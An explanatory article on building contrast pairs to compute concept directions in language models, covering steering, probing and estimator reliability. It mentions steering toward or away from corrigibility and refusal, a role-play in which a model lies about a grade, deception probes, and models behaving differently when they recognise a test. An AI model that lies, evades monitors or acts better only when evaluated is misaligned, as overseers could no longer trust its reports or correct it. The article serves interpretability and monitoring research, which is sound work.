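# Contrast pairs for finding concept directions in language models, and how reliable the directions are

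## What is a contrast pair, and why should it isolate a concept?

A contrast pair is two inputs that match as closely as possible, except that one expresses a particular concept and the other lacks it or expresses its opposite. An honest and a dishonest answer to the same question are one example. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers to predict the next word or word fragment. Interpretability research tries to work out which of these numbers carry which information, and contrast pairs are one of its standard tools. Researchers subtract the model's internal numbers for one input from those for the other, usually over many pairs, to get a concept direction, a vector that they take to stand for the concept. They use it to detect the concept in new text and to push a model toward the concept while it generates text.

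For this to work, the two texts in each pair should differ in the concept and in nothing else that matters, and the model has to represent the concept as a direction.

### One pair, followed through a model

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their pairs from multiple-choice questions about how an AI system would behave. One question is whether the model consents to being changed so that it uses more slang and less formal language. The concept here is corrigibility, roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct or alter it, so the positive input is the question followed by the letter A, for yes, and the negative input is the same question followed by the letter B, for no.

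A tokenizer cuts each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token its number in a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table then replaces that number with a vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of the word "cat", which might become token 1777 and then a vector that begins with 0.41. Every token's vector has the same length, which is 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019. Each layer computes an update for every token position from that position and the ones before it, and adds the update to the vector already there. The running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, here the residual stream at the answer letter.

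Information in these models flows only from left to right, so the two runs produce identical activations until they reach the letter. The activation at that position reflects which letter it is and, after enough layers, what that letter means as an answer to the question. Panickssery and colleagues subtracted the negative activation from the positive one, did the same for the other questions about corrigibility, and averaged the differences. The result is the mean difference, which equals the average activation on the positive inputs minus the average on the negative inputs.

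A single pair of this kind would not be enough, because the difference in activations could come from agreement to a change or from the letter A. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the activations by letter, but could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal, in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the separation by behaviour appeared suddenly between layers 9 and 10. Subtracting activations at an earlier layer would still have produced a vector, but it would hardly have represented refusal.

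Judging how good such a vector is requires some geometry. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in its vector, and the difference between two activations is an arrow from one point to the other. A direction is that arrow without regard to its length. The projection of an activation onto a direction measures how far the activation extends along it. It is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, divided by the length of the direction's vector. The cosine similarity of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In 1,600 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically within a few hundredths of zero, so even a cosine of 0.3 is far larger than chance would produce.

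### What the subtraction removes

The reasoning behind contrast pairs fits in one line. For each pair,

difference = concept + consistent side difference + noise.

Subtracting one activation from the other removes whatever contributes equally to both, such as the question's topic, language and format. Noise is everything that differs between the two sides of a pair but favours neither side over the whole set. Averaging shrinks it. If the noise is independent from pair to pair, its typical size falls with the square root of the number of pairs, so averaging a hundred pairs reduces it to about a tenth of its size in a single pair. This is why Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs. Averaging does not reduce a consistent side difference, which is an attribute other than the target concept that differs in the same direction across pairs.

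Answer letters can be either noise or a consistent side difference, depending on how they are assigned. If A is the corrigible option in half of the questions and B in the other half, the effect of the letter averages out. But if A is always the corrigible option, the letter differs in the same way in every pair, so adding more pairs doesn't remove its effect.

Suppose a model's activations have only three numbers, which track the topic, the concept and the length of the text, in that order. (The numbers in a real model's activations don't come with such labels.) A positive input has the activation (5, 2, 1) and its negative partner has (5, 0, 1). The difference is (0, 2, 0), because the shared topic and length cancel and only the concept is left. If every positive text is also longer, so that the positive activation is (5, 2, 2), the difference becomes (0, 2, 1). This is about 27 degrees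 away from the concept direction, a cosine similarity of 0.89. If the positive text were instead longer in one pair and shorter by the same amount in the next, the differences (0, 2, 1) and (0, 2, −1) would average to (0, 2, 0).

The 27-degree error makes the direction respond to length as well as to the concept. If we score activations by their dot product with (0, 2, 1), the short text that expresses the concept, (5, 2, 1), scores 5. A text without the concept, (5, 0, 5), also scores 5, only because it is long. Adding (0, 2, 1) to an activation to strengthen the concept also makes the text longer.

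Real pairs are prone to this error. *AmbiSteer* (2026) points out that freely written responses may differ in length and wording as well as in the intended concept. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives the example of a direction for age, which also changes gender if most of the old people in the examples are men. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately created an imbalance by taking about 90% of the examples from one cluster of topics. A direction computed from class averages then had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction.

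Changing only one word does not guarantee that a pair isolates the concept. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with a hundred different subjects and only the last word changed. Averaging over the subjects removes what is peculiar to chefs or teachers. But the last word is always "happy" or "sad", so the average keeps anything else that distinguishes those two words in the model, such as how common each one is.

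### The assumption that concepts are directions

The line above also treats the concept as the same vector in every pair, which is an assumption about the model. The general version of this assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a concept as linearly encoded if there is one direction such that, for every two inputs that differ in this concept alone, the difference of their vectors is a positive multiple of that direction. Only the length of the difference can vary between pairs. The projection onto the direction is usually also taken to give the strength of the concept, and *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) notes that detecting and manipulating a concept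 would then both reduce to vector arithmetic.

Contrast pairs were in use before today's language models. Around 2013, researchers found that in word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word, the difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) turned this into a procedure for finding a concept. They took ten word pairs that differ mainly in gender, including she/he, daughter/son and Mary/John, and computed the ten differences in an embedding trained on Google News text. The differences were not parallel, which Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute to the different associations of each pair, the randomness of word counts in a finite body of text, and second meanings, such as the verbs "man" and "grandfather". Still, a single direction accounted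 for most of the variation among the ten differences, much more than the leading direction does among ten random vectors. They used it as the gender direction.

Their results also show that even a good pair can at best isolate a concept as the model has learned it. When they projected occupations onto the difference between "she" and "he", homemaker, nurse and receptionist came out at the female extreme, and maestro, skipper and protégé at the male extreme. Poor pair construction doesn't explain this, because "she" and "he" are about as clean as a pair can be. The embedding had learned the stereotypes from news text as part of its representation of gender.

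In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) applied the approach to the inner layers of image classifiers. To find a direction for "striped", they collected photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. They called the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector. The change in the network's "zebra" score after a small step along this vector shows how sensitive the score is to stripes. The photographs aren't paired by background or lighting, so differences in these cancel only to the extent that the two sets match on average. A variant that compares two related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, is closer to a contrast pair. Kim and colleagues also noted that the procedure always returns a vector, even for a randomly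 chosen set of images. They repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and kept only the concepts whose scores were consistent across the runs.

One reason to expect the linear representation hypothesis to hold is that much of a network's computation consists of linear maps. Braun adds that the repeated rescaling of activations between layers may favour information stored in their direction over information stored in their length. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features linearly, from a weak version, that they represent some features linearly. The strong version is false. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. Some recurrent networks,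 an older design, store a token's position in concentric shells.

Averaging the differences between contrast pairs can fail to find a direction even when a model represents the concept in an orderly way. Suppose the model represents the days of the week as points on a perfect circle, the concept is "one day later", and each pair is a day and the day after it. The seven differences lead around the circle and back to the starting point, so they sum to zero. Their mean is therefore also zero and gives no direction for the concept.

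The weak version has survived, though Lee and colleagues object that it is nearly impossible to refute, since any counterexample can count as one of the other features. They want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. Two of their examples support this. A well-known set of word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in an early test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. And in a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99% at telling which pieces belonged to the player whose turn it was. The information was linear under the second description, which nobody had tried at first. Writing a contrast pair also commits its author to one description of the concept.

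A linear classifier can also separate positive from negative inputs perfectly when the pairs have no common direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes this distinction. The positive activations may all lie on one side of a boundary while each differs from its negative partner in a different direction. A direction fitted to the boundary will sort the inputs correctly, but moving a negative input's activation along it will not produce the activation of its positive partner.

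### Reading and steering

That last case separates the two uses of a concept direction, which *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) calls reading and control. Reading means projecting a new activation onto the direction and using the result as a score. A direction used this way is called a probe. The usual measure of a probe's quality is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing an alarm threshold, but it can overstate how well a probe works when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs; at 1%, it caught 18.9%.

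To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the direction to its activations as it runs. A direction used this way is called a steering vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) did this in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* with one pair of words, "Love" minus "Hate". With the vector added, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult. Panickssery and colleagues tested their corrigibility vector on 50 questions they had not used to make it. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, adding the vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45.

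Zou and colleagues cautioned that the best direction for reading a concept is not necessarily the best for steering, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. If a concept shifts activations along some direction, the mean difference recovers that direction, which is the natural one to add when steering. An accurate probe, however, has to discount whatever else makes activations vary along that direction, so its own direction differs from the mean difference. In the three-number model, suppose that the concept raises both the second and the third number, but the third also varies widely with the length of the text. A steering vector should then include the third number, while a probe should give it little weight.

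Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a feature can be linearly decoded from a model's activations and whether the model's later computation uses it. Decoding the feature accurately supports only the first claim. Testing the second requires changing the activation and observing what happens to the output.

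## What kinds of pairs do researchers build, and for what purpose?

Researchers build contrast pairs to steer models, monitor them, or study how they represent a concept. One set of pairs can serve all three purposes. The common constructions differ in how much the two sides share, what counts as the negative side, and the token position where researchers read the activations.

### Short prompts and opposed instructions

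The simplest pair is two short prompts. Turner and colleagues paired "Love" with "Hate", and "weddings" with an empty prompt. The second pair gave them a vector for making GPT-2-XL talk about weddings. They padded the shorter prompt until both had the same number of tokens, subtracted the activations at each position, and added the differences to the activations at the start of the user's prompt. The steering vector is therefore a short series of vectors, one for each position. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered outputs contained words related to weddings, against about 2% without steering.

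With a single pair, differences unrelated to the concept can't average out, and the two prompts can be hard to line up. Another pair that Turner and colleagues used was "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The two extra words push the rest of the sentence back, so if each word is one token, the subtraction compares "talk" with "do" and "weddings" with "talk", and the shared words after "I" don't cancel. The vector still made the model talk about weddings, but Turner and colleagues report that they tried different pairs until they found ones that worked. This took only minutes, which is much of the method's appeal.

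Many words have no natural second prompt to pair with them. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) uses a neighbouring concept as the negative side. To separate "bank" from "treasury", for example, a language model writes a list of clues for each, as in a word-guessing game. Both lists include "money" and "finance", which keeps the subject the same, but only the "bank" list has "teller" and only the "treasury" list has "bonds".

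Researchers can build a pair from opposite instructions and keep the main text identical. To find a direction for honesty, Zou and colleagues took true statements from an existing dataset and presented each one as the model's own reply. They put the instruction "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world" before the reply in one version, and the same sentence with "a dishonest person" in the other. They read the activations at every token of the reply. The reply's tokens are the same in both versions, so any difference between their activations must come from the instruction.

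The negative side instructs the model to be dishonest, but the statement is true on both sides, so neither input contains a lie. The pairs directly capture how an instruction to be dishonest changes the processing of a true sentence. Whether the same direction appears when a model lies has to be tested separately. Other instruction pairs of this kind are less closely matched. For power-seeking, Zou and colleagues contrasted "an ambitious, power-seeking" person with "a docile, power-aversive" one, so ambition and docility vary together with the concept.

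### Answers to the same question

In the multiple-choice pairs of Panickssery and colleagues, the negative answer expresses the opposite behaviour, and the activations come from the answer letter, the only token that differs. Subtracting one activation from the other therefore never cancels the effect of the token itself, whereas it does when the same reply follows opposed instructions. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) still uses this format, for corrigibility, hallucination and myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later).

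Panickssery and colleagues took most of their questions from a human-written set about the risks of advanced AI, and had GPT-4 write the questions on hallucination and refusal. When they let the model continue after the appended letter, it typically justified the answer, even a sycophantic one that it would normally have disagreed with. This is some evidence that the letter evokes the behaviour and doesn't just label it.

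Much later work has relied on questions written by language models. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) generated 154 datasets for testing what models say about themselves, their views and their goals. For 133 of these, they described a kind of person to a language model, such as someone who "subscribes to Christianity", and asked for first-person statements that this person would agree with and others would not. Swapping "agree" and "disagree" in the request produced statements for the other label. They sampled 5,000 statements per label. A second model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, then estimated how likely each label was to be right, and they kept up to 500 examples per label, choosing those with the most confident estimates.

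Crowdworkers checked samples from every dataset, rating the statements' relevance 4.4 out of 5 on average and judging 95.5% of the labels correct. They also noticed that the statements lacked variety, were of lower quality on complex topics, and tended to express strong versions of each behaviour. This tendency matters for contrast pairs because a direction computed from extreme statements may not respond to mild ones.

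Perez and colleagues designed the datasets as tests in which a model says whether it would make a given statement. Appending "Yes" to one copy of the question and "No" to another turns each item into a contrast pair. The test for the personality trait openness includes the statement "I dislike reading fictional stories". An open person would reject it, so the input ending in "No" is the positive one. The datasets contain about as many statements to reject as to accept, so "Yes" is the positive answer in about half of the pairs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues built pairs from 40 datasets, most of them from this collection, for *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They randomised which letter and which word stood for the positive answer, and read the activations at the answer token.

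All of these pairs contrast stated attitudes. Perez and colleagues caution that a model may produce "I desire wealth" only because it is a likely continuation of the text, so the answers do not establish that the model has the desire. Researchers have also looked for what a model represents as true, using pairs of opposite answers without labeling which one is correct.

### Replies that the model writes itself

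Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes pairs built from text the model generates. The user names and describes a character trait, and an automated pipeline writes prompts that elicit opposing behaviours. For the trait "evil", one system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) might tell the model to be malicious and another to be considerate. The persona vector is the difference in activations between replies that show the trait and replies that do not. Anthropic tested the method mainly on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

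These pairs come closer to the behaviour itself, because the model actually writes a malicious or sycophantic reply. But the replies can differ in every word, and often in length and tone. Their tokens no longer line up, so the replies can only be compared as wholes. The meaning of "negative" also changes, because although the two prompts push the model in opposite directions, a reply counts as negative if it merely lacks the trait. A reply that isn't evil may be kind, or it may be a plain answer about train times.

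The context shared by both sides of a pair can also affect the result. Researchers usually compute trait vectors while the model plays its default role, a helpful assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports recomputing them after prompting the model to adopt other personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness varied with the persona, and these differences corresponded to differences in how steering worked and how well the probes detected the trait. Because the persona is the same on both sides of every pair, its own contribution cancels, but its influence on how the model represents assertiveness remains.

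### Unmatched sets and matched stories

Some researchers compare two sets of inputs without matching individual ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared 128 harmful requests from four collections with 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. One harmful request in their experiments was for a defamatory article about a president's heroin addiction, and one harmless request was for three health benefits of yoga. The two share almost nothing except the chat format. The negative side of this contrast is the absence of harm rather than its opposite.

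Arditi and colleagues read the activations at the template tokens after the request, the fixed markers that end the user's turn and open the assistant's. These markers are the same in every prompt, and the model processes them after it has the whole request and just before it responds. Each combination of marker and layer gives a candidate direction, so five markers and 32 layers, for example, would give 160. They tested every candidate on 32 further requests of each kind and chose the one that best removed refusals when erased from the activations and caused refusals when added, with little other change in behaviour. This selection step ties the direction to refusal, since the requests themselves differ in harmfulness.

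When the direction is a mean difference, it doesn't matter which harmful request is paired with which harmless one, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Matching helps only by removing other consistent differences between the two sets, such as differences in style. Unmatched sets are still common. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 harmful requests from one collection and 450 harmless ones from Alpaca, and takes the activations at the last token.

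*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) averages the activations on texts with the desired property and subtracts the average on a sample of training data, rather than on texts chosen to lack the property. The sample is ordinary text, some of which may express the concept.

Matched stories have more in common than unmatched sets but less than pairs that differ by a single word. To find a direction for risk, Zou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a one-sentence background event followed by possible next actions that were very risky, moderately risky or not risky. For example, a hiker might reach a damaged bridge, then run across it in one version and turn back in another. They told GPT-3.5 not to describe how the action turned out. Otherwise the risky versions might have had more bad endings, and the direction could have represented misfortune instead of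 risk.

Zou and colleagues computed the direction from 50 such pairs. They put each story inside a prompt that asked about the amount of risk in it, and read the model's activations at the last token, just before it would have answered. In a similar experiment on how pleasant a situation is, leaving out the prompt greatly reduced accuracy. A language model can easily write stories like these in large numbers.

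The following table compares the constructions.

| Construction | Same on both sides | What differs | Negative side | Token position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two single prompts | Little or nothing | A word or phrase | Opposite, or an empty prompt | Every position, after padding |
| Opposed instructions | The reply | A few words of the instruction | Opposite | Every token of the reply |
| Question with an answer appended | The question | The answer letter or word | Opposite | The answer |
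| Opposed system prompts | The model's default role | The system prompt and the reply | Absence | The reply |
| Unmatched sets | The chat format | The whole request | Absence | Template tokens after the request |
| Matched stories | The background event | The action taken | Absence, or a smaller amount | The last token of a prompt about the story |

### Absence or opposite

Changing the negative side of the pairs changes the direction, even if the positive side stays the same. Suppose each activation has two numbers, one for how positive a feeling is and one for how intense it is. A neutral text has the activation (0, 0), a loving one (1, 1) and a hateful one (−1, 1). Love minus hate is (2, 0), because their shared intensity cancels. Love minus neutral is (1, 1), which keeps the intensity. The two directions are 45 degrees apart, although both could reasonably be labelled "love".

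The two directions also behave differently as probes. With love minus hate, the loving text scores 2, the neutral text 0 and the hateful text −2. With love minus neutral, the loving text still scores 2, but the neutral and hateful texts both score 0, so the probe would miss a change from indifference to hatred. Love minus neutral may be better for steering, though, because adding (1, 1) to the neutral activation produces exactly the activation of the loving text. Adding half of love minus hate, (2, 0), gives (1, 0), a positive feeling without any intensity.

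Some concepts leave researchers little choice of contrast. Weddings have no opposite, and a sentence that denies talking about weddings still mentions them. For deception, the opposite and the absence are nearly the same, because a statement without deception is a sincere one. But a monitor for deception will mostly process text that is neither clearly honest nor clearly deceptive, such as recipes or computer code. Pairs of honest and dishonest statements don't determine how that text will score, so researchers have to test neutral text separately before setting an alarm threshold.

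### Steering, understanding and monitoring

Researchers most often build the pairs described above for steering, and they now study many behaviours at once. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 67 behaviours, from concision to detecting harmful intent. They contrasted prompts that express each behaviour with prompts that suppress it. In two of their three models, 52 of the 67 directions reliably changed the intended behaviour, and in the third, 47 did.

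This kind of steering has a longer history in image models than in language models. Turner and colleagues mention work from 2016 that made faces in images smile by shifting activations along a direction for smiles. Researchers have also applied the same subtraction to text embeddings, the vectors that represent a prompt, to test whether image generators can still produce concepts that their developers tried to remove.

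Other studies use the directions mainly to understand how a model works. Arditi and colleagues used steering experiments to study how chat models come to refuse requests. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, use persona vectors to audit openly available models. They argue that prompting alone does not reveal which behaviours a model suppresses or resists after training.

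Zou and colleagues used their stories to test whether a model's representations of different concepts fit together. Risk is the expected size of a loss, so it should follow from how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. They found separate directions for probability, utility (how good an outcome is) and risk in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. A second model wrote five plausible consequences of each action. The researchers calculated a risk from the probability and utility scores of these consequences, and compared it with the score on the risk direction. After a logarithmic transformation, the two showed a clear linear relationship, especially in the earlier layers. This is better evidence that the direction represents risk than a high score on held-out pairs would be, because it tests a relation between concepts. It isn't conclusive, since stories that sound unpleasant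 could raise both the calculated risk and the score on the risk direction.

A probe used for monitoring has to work on text that looks nothing like the pairs. Zou and colleagues turned their honesty direction into a lie detector by summing each token's dishonesty scores across the middle 20 layers. In one test, the model played a student who had received a D− and thrown away the teacher's gradebook. When asked for the grade, the model told the truth. When the prompt added that the student needed a good grade, the model claimed a B+, and the detector responded more strongly. But the detector also responded to the phrase "say that I did better", where the model was only discussing a lie. This sensitivity to dishonesty as a topic could cause false alarms in conversations about lying.

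Anthropic monitors character traits in a similar way. It measured how active persona vectors were under system prompts that encouraged a trait to different degrees. The "evil" vector tended to be active before the model began an evil reply. Anthropic also used the vectors to screen training data. A model became most sycophantic when trained on the examples that most strongly activated the sycophancy vector, and the method caught some examples that a language model judge had not flagged as harmful.

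A more recent target is evaluation awareness, where a model distinguishes tests from real use. A model that behaves better when tested will look safer in safety tests than it is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites reports of evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents developers publish about new models' capabilities and safety. In one case, from a 2026 Anthropic document, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model wrote too often that it was being tested. That decision relied on the model's written output. A probe might also detect when a model represents a situation as a test without writing about it.

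Heidari and colleagues built such a probe from only 16 pairs, with prompts such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They read the activations at the last token, which is the colon in both of these prompts, so the activations differ only because of the words before it. The negative prompts describe the alternative situation, since a conversation is normally either a test or real use.

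They then tried the probe on real user conversations and on prompts from an honesty benchmark, in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At the best layer of each model the AUROC was above 0.7, and a random direction did not produce the same separation, though at several layers the probe did worse than guessing. The test prompts also differ from real conversations in style and subject, which may explain some of the separation. At least 93.9% of each model's replies to the honesty benchmark contained no sign of evaluation awareness. The probe did not predict which replies would contain one, with a rank correlation below 0.19 at every layer of every model.

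## How is a direction computed from the pairs, and does the method matter?

A model produces a positive and a negative activation for each of N pairs, and researchers need to turn these into a single vector. Let d₁, d₂, …, d_N be the differences, each the positive activation minus the negative one. Most published directions come from one of four estimators: a single difference, the mean difference, the first principal component of the differences, or a linear classifier. These often give similar vectors, but each solves a different mathematical problem. For some sets of pairs, the mean difference points exactly along the concept direction while the first principal component is at right angles to it.

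### Four estimators

The simplest estimator is the difference from a single pair, v = d₁. Turner and colleagues steered with vectors of this kind, and Zou and colleagues included the difference between the tokens "Love" and "Hate" among their directions for utility. Zou and colleagues also used single differences in a setting where the noise of one pair matters less. They ran an input under two opposed instructions, subtracted one activation from the other, and added the result while the model answered that same input. The input's topic and wording cancel in the subtraction. This method steered much better than one fixed vector for all inputs, but it requires extra runs of the model for every input.

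The mean difference is v = (d₁ + … + d_N)/N. Its length is meaningful as well as its direction, because adding v once moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one.

The first principal component is the direction along which a set of points varies most. To find it for the differences, software normally subtracts their mean d̄ from each of them, a step called centring. It then looks for the vector u of length 1 that maximises

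(u·(d₁ − d̄))² + … + (u·(d_N − d̄))²,

where the dot stands for the sum of the entry-by-entry products. The idea is that if the two sides of each pair match in everything except the concept, the concept should account for most of the variation. The calculation doesn't use labels, so it works even if nobody has marked which input in each pair is the positive one. (Another label-free approach looks for a direction along which the model's answers are logically consistent.) Zou and colleagues relied mainly on principal components, and reported that 5 to 128 examples were usually enough. The component has no natural length, and its sign is arbitrary, since u and −u give the same sum.

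The most common linear classifier is logistic regression. It gives each activation h a score, w·h + b, and converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), that the input is positive. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and w is the direction. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* instead trains the classifier on the differences between paired activations. Taking these differences before training removes whatever the two inputs share.

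The Fisher discriminant is a classifier that needs no training, because a formula gives its direction:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Here μ₊ − μ₋ is the mean difference, and Σ is the within-class covariance, a table of how widely each number in the activation varies among inputs of the same class and how the numbers vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to numbers that vary widely for reasons unrelated to the concept. If both classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC. Some probes also erase a known nuisance, an attribute other than the target concept that may also differ between the two sides.

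### How a principal component can miss the concept

Suppose each activation has two numbers, the first tracking the concept and the second tracking a nuisance such as length. Two pairs give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their mean is (2, 0), which is the concept alone. Centring subtracts this mean from both differences, leaving (0, 1) and (0, −1). This removes the concept because it differs by the same amount in both pairs. Only the nuisance still varies, so the first principal component is (0, 1).

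Leaving out the centring solves the problem in this case. The squared projections of the original differences sum to 8 along the concept and 2 along the nuisance, so the component is (1, 0). But if the differences are (2, 3) and (2, −3), the sums are 8 and 18, and the uncentred version also returns the nuisance direction.

| Differences | Mean difference | First component, centred | First component, uncentred |
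|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (2, −1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (2, 3) and (2, −3) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In this two-number model, the uncentred principal component points along the concept direction only if the concept difference is larger than the typical nuisance difference. Adding pairs improves the mean difference but not the principal component, because it doesn't shrink the typical nuisance difference.

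Researchers can also avoid the damage from centring by reversing some of the subtractions. For behaviours such as honesty, Zou and colleagues multiplied every second difference by −1 before computing the component. When about half of the differences point backwards, their mean is usually close to zero and centring changes little. For example, if (2, 1) and (2, −1) each appear in both orders, the mean is zero and the component is (1, 0). If (2, 3) and (2, −3) each appear in both orders, the component is still (0, 1), because reversing a difference doesn't change the size of its nuisance. Zou and colleagues also reported that shuffling the pairs before subtracting increased the variance that the component captured. This is expected if the shuffle puts the negative input first in about half of the pairs, because centring then removes little of what the differences have in common.

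The order matters because the software centres whatever it receives. Floyed (2024), in *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers*, adapted the code of Zou and colleagues for another library. This version subtracts the mean of its inputs before computing the component, and that part of the code doesn't check the order of the pairs. It then uses the labels to choose the sign, reversing the direction if the positive input more often has the lower projection of the two. This can correct a direction that points backwards along the concept, but it can't turn a direction for the nuisance into one for the concept.

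*Two bugs in repeng*, by the developer bamdad, describes how this failure arises in repeng, an open-source library for computing steering vectors. To get a vector for oceans, bamdad used the prompt "Tell me about oceans." as the positive side of every pair and varied only the negative side, using a list of unrelated words. The mean of the differences is the ocean activation minus the average of the negatives, which is the intended direction. Centring the differences removes this mean and leaves only the variation among the negatives. At every layer, the library's direction had a cosine similarity of 1.000, ignoring sign, with the first principal component of the negatives alone.

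Measuring split-half agreement, the cosine similarity between directions computed from separate halves of the pairs, would have revealed the problem. This agreement was about 0.1–0.4 for the principal component and 0.98 for the mean difference. The library also used a randomised algorithm without fixing its random seed, so identical inputs gave a different vector on each run. For weak or abstract concepts, the cosine similarity between runs fell to 0.52–0.90.

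bamdad limits the first finding to pairs with a constant positive side. When both sides vary, a centred component can still find the concept if some pairs express it much more strongly than others. With the differences (1, 0) and (3, 0), centring leaves (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which still lie along the concept. The method then depends on the concept's strength varying from pair to pair, although a careful author would usually try to keep it constant.

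Real pairs often contain large differences unrelated to the concept. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) looked for a direction that separates correct from incorrect programs. One of its tasks is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. The incorrect program goes through the odd positions instead, but it is also written as a loop, while the correct program is a single expression, and the two use different variable names. If style varies more than correctness across such pairs, the principal component captures style and loses the correctness signal. The mean difference keeps that signal but mixes it with every other attribute that consistently differs between correct and incorrect programs.

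### The case for the mean difference

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, gave a mathematical argument for the mean difference. They looked for the vector v that, when added to each negative activation, brings it as close as possible to its positive partner. Their measure of closeness is the average squared distance, which splits into two parts:

average of ‖dᵢ − v‖² = average of ‖dᵢ − d̄‖² + ‖d̄ − v‖².

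Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v equals the mean difference d̄. This holds for any set of pairs with finite averages.

However, the theorem is about distances between activations, while steering is meant to change behaviour. Squared distance counts every dimension equally, whether or not the model's later layers use it.

Im and Li therefore also tested the estimators on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, with seven behaviours that included corrigibility, refusal and wealth-seeking. They added every vector at layer 13 and used separate validation questions to choose its multiplier, between 0.5 and 3. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference produced the highest average probability of the intended answer for all seven behaviours. For corrigibility, this probability was 86% with the mean difference, 79% with the classifier and 64% with the principal component.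 When they subtracted the vectors to suppress the behaviours, the mean difference again had the largest effect on all seven.

Plots of the corrigibility activations help explain the ranking. The difference between the positive and negative activations was almost at right angles to the principal component, much as in the two-number example. The classifier's direction was similar to the mean difference, but its vector was much shorter. Im and Li set its length to the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and the multiplier could not exceed 3. The classifier may therefore have done worse partly because it steered more weakly, rather than because its direction was worse.

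The results for written answers were less one-sided. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how well it matched the behaviour. Im and Li then measured the gap between the ratings after adding each vector and after subtracting it. The mean difference produced the largest gap for four behaviours and the classifier for the other three. For corrigibility, the gap was 7.6 points with the classifier and 2.3 with the mean difference.

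On multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model already preferred the intended answer, the mean difference lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The classifier raised it for all seven, by 1 to 12 points. The objective covers only how to move negative activations, so an activation that is already positive can be pushed too far. Given these losses, the mean difference's overall lead must come from large gains on questions the model would otherwise have answered the other way.

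### Why the best probe can be a weaker steering vector

The Fisher discriminant and the mean difference can point in quite different directions even with unlimited data. In the earlier example, a concept raises two numbers, and the second also varies with the length of the text. If the concept raises both by 2, the mean difference is (2, 2). If the two numbers vary independently among inputs of the same class, with variances of 1 and 9, the Fisher discriminant divides each entry of the mean difference by its variance. This gives (2, 2/9), which is the same direction as (9, 1).

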